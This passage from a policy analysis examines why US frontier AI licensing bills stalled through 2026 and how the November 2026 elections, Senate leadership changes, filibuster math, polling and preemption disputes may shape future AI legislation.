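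Congress has sometimes passed large bipartisan laws after a crisis. Solender cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed after the January 6 attack and the first year of the pandemic. Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". The Hugging Face incident alarmed specialists, but most voters had not lost money, services or relatives because of it. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, seemed to accept the distinction, saying that senators should return to Washington before the election if AI caused a catastrophe and otherwise take up the subject afterward.

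### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and will take control on January 3, 2027. They can then decide which bills reach the floor and subpoena documents, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Johnson and Cruz will lose the positions they used to hold up AI bills, though Cruz can still object to unanimous consent. Cantwell would normally take over the Commerce Committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI.

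Chuck Schumer will lead the Senate again after defeating Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had proposed changing the filibuster. Schumer chose Schatz as his deputy (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). Van Hollen had also promised to advance bills on mandatory independent evaluation and developer liability and to set up a joint committee on AI (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority*). In a letter to both candidates, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and suggested a select committee (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wanted senators to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control.

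Democrats can now pass a licensing bill through the House on their own, but they can't enact one without Republican votes. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach 60. To override a Trump veto, they would need at least 11 Republicans in a full Senate, as well as two-thirds of the House. None of the three main bills pending in early December would preempt stronger state laws, although preemption was what the White House wanted most from a federal AI law.

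Public opinion may persuade some Republicans to support licensing. Hickok and Rotenberg report that 56 percent of voters in exit polls named AI and data centers as a crucial or major influence on their choice. They also cite a June 2026 Pew survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. But the exit poll question combined AI with data centers, and 76 percent of voters opposed a new data center in their own community. A senator can satisfy those voters by opposing a local data center, without supporting a license for frontier models.

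*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. A standard is more likely than a license because audits and incident reports already appeal to Republicans such as Obernolte. Democrats could also attach AI provisions to a bill Trump needs, such as one funding the government or the military, as Republicans tried to do with preemption.

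### Weighing the causes

No single explanation covers the whole period. In 2023 and 2024, the sponsors did not finish writing their bill, and Senate leaders focused on closed forums and a roadmap that postponed the question of licensing. Republicans also controlled the House, so even a finished bill would probably have failed. Trump's opposition doesn't explain those years, because Biden was president and had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Industry opposition doesn't explain 2023 either, since several leading companies were asking for licensing.

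In 2025 the White House, the largest developers and Republican leaders in Congress opposed mandatory approval, which is enough to explain why no licensing law passed that year. By the fall of 2026 the companies were divided and many senators wanted to act, so the decisions of a few leaders mattered more. Johnson would not schedule a vote, and Trump dismissed the danger. Preemption of state law was the biggest obstacle to a compromise, because it was the main thing Republicans wanted from a federal law and the main thing safety groups would not accept.

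The 60-vote rule made all these problems worse, but it did not stop any particular bill. Objections to licensing helped push sponsors toward audits, reporting and stop orders, which is why so few of the bills in the table would have required a license.

Public participation seems to have played almost no part. The Bennet–Welch bill gave outsiders the most rights and got no further than bills that gave them none. None of the leaders who held up AI bills in 2026 objected that outsiders would have too many rights or too few. Cruz came closest to an argument about procedure when he called for independent judges, who would mainly benefit companies facing an order. In September, Trahan argued for public visibility rather than participation when she defended her bill as putting AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of inside the national security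 agencies.

Stronger participation rights might have reduced support for a bill. NetChoice was already worried about showing trade secrets to licensed auditors, and it would have been even less willing to give outsiders a right to read an application file. Those rights might also have won support from groups that wanted to be heard before a release, such as consumer groups or hospitals. No sponsor of a frontier AI bill has tested either possibility, because none has proposed a right for outsiders to take part in decisions on particular models.
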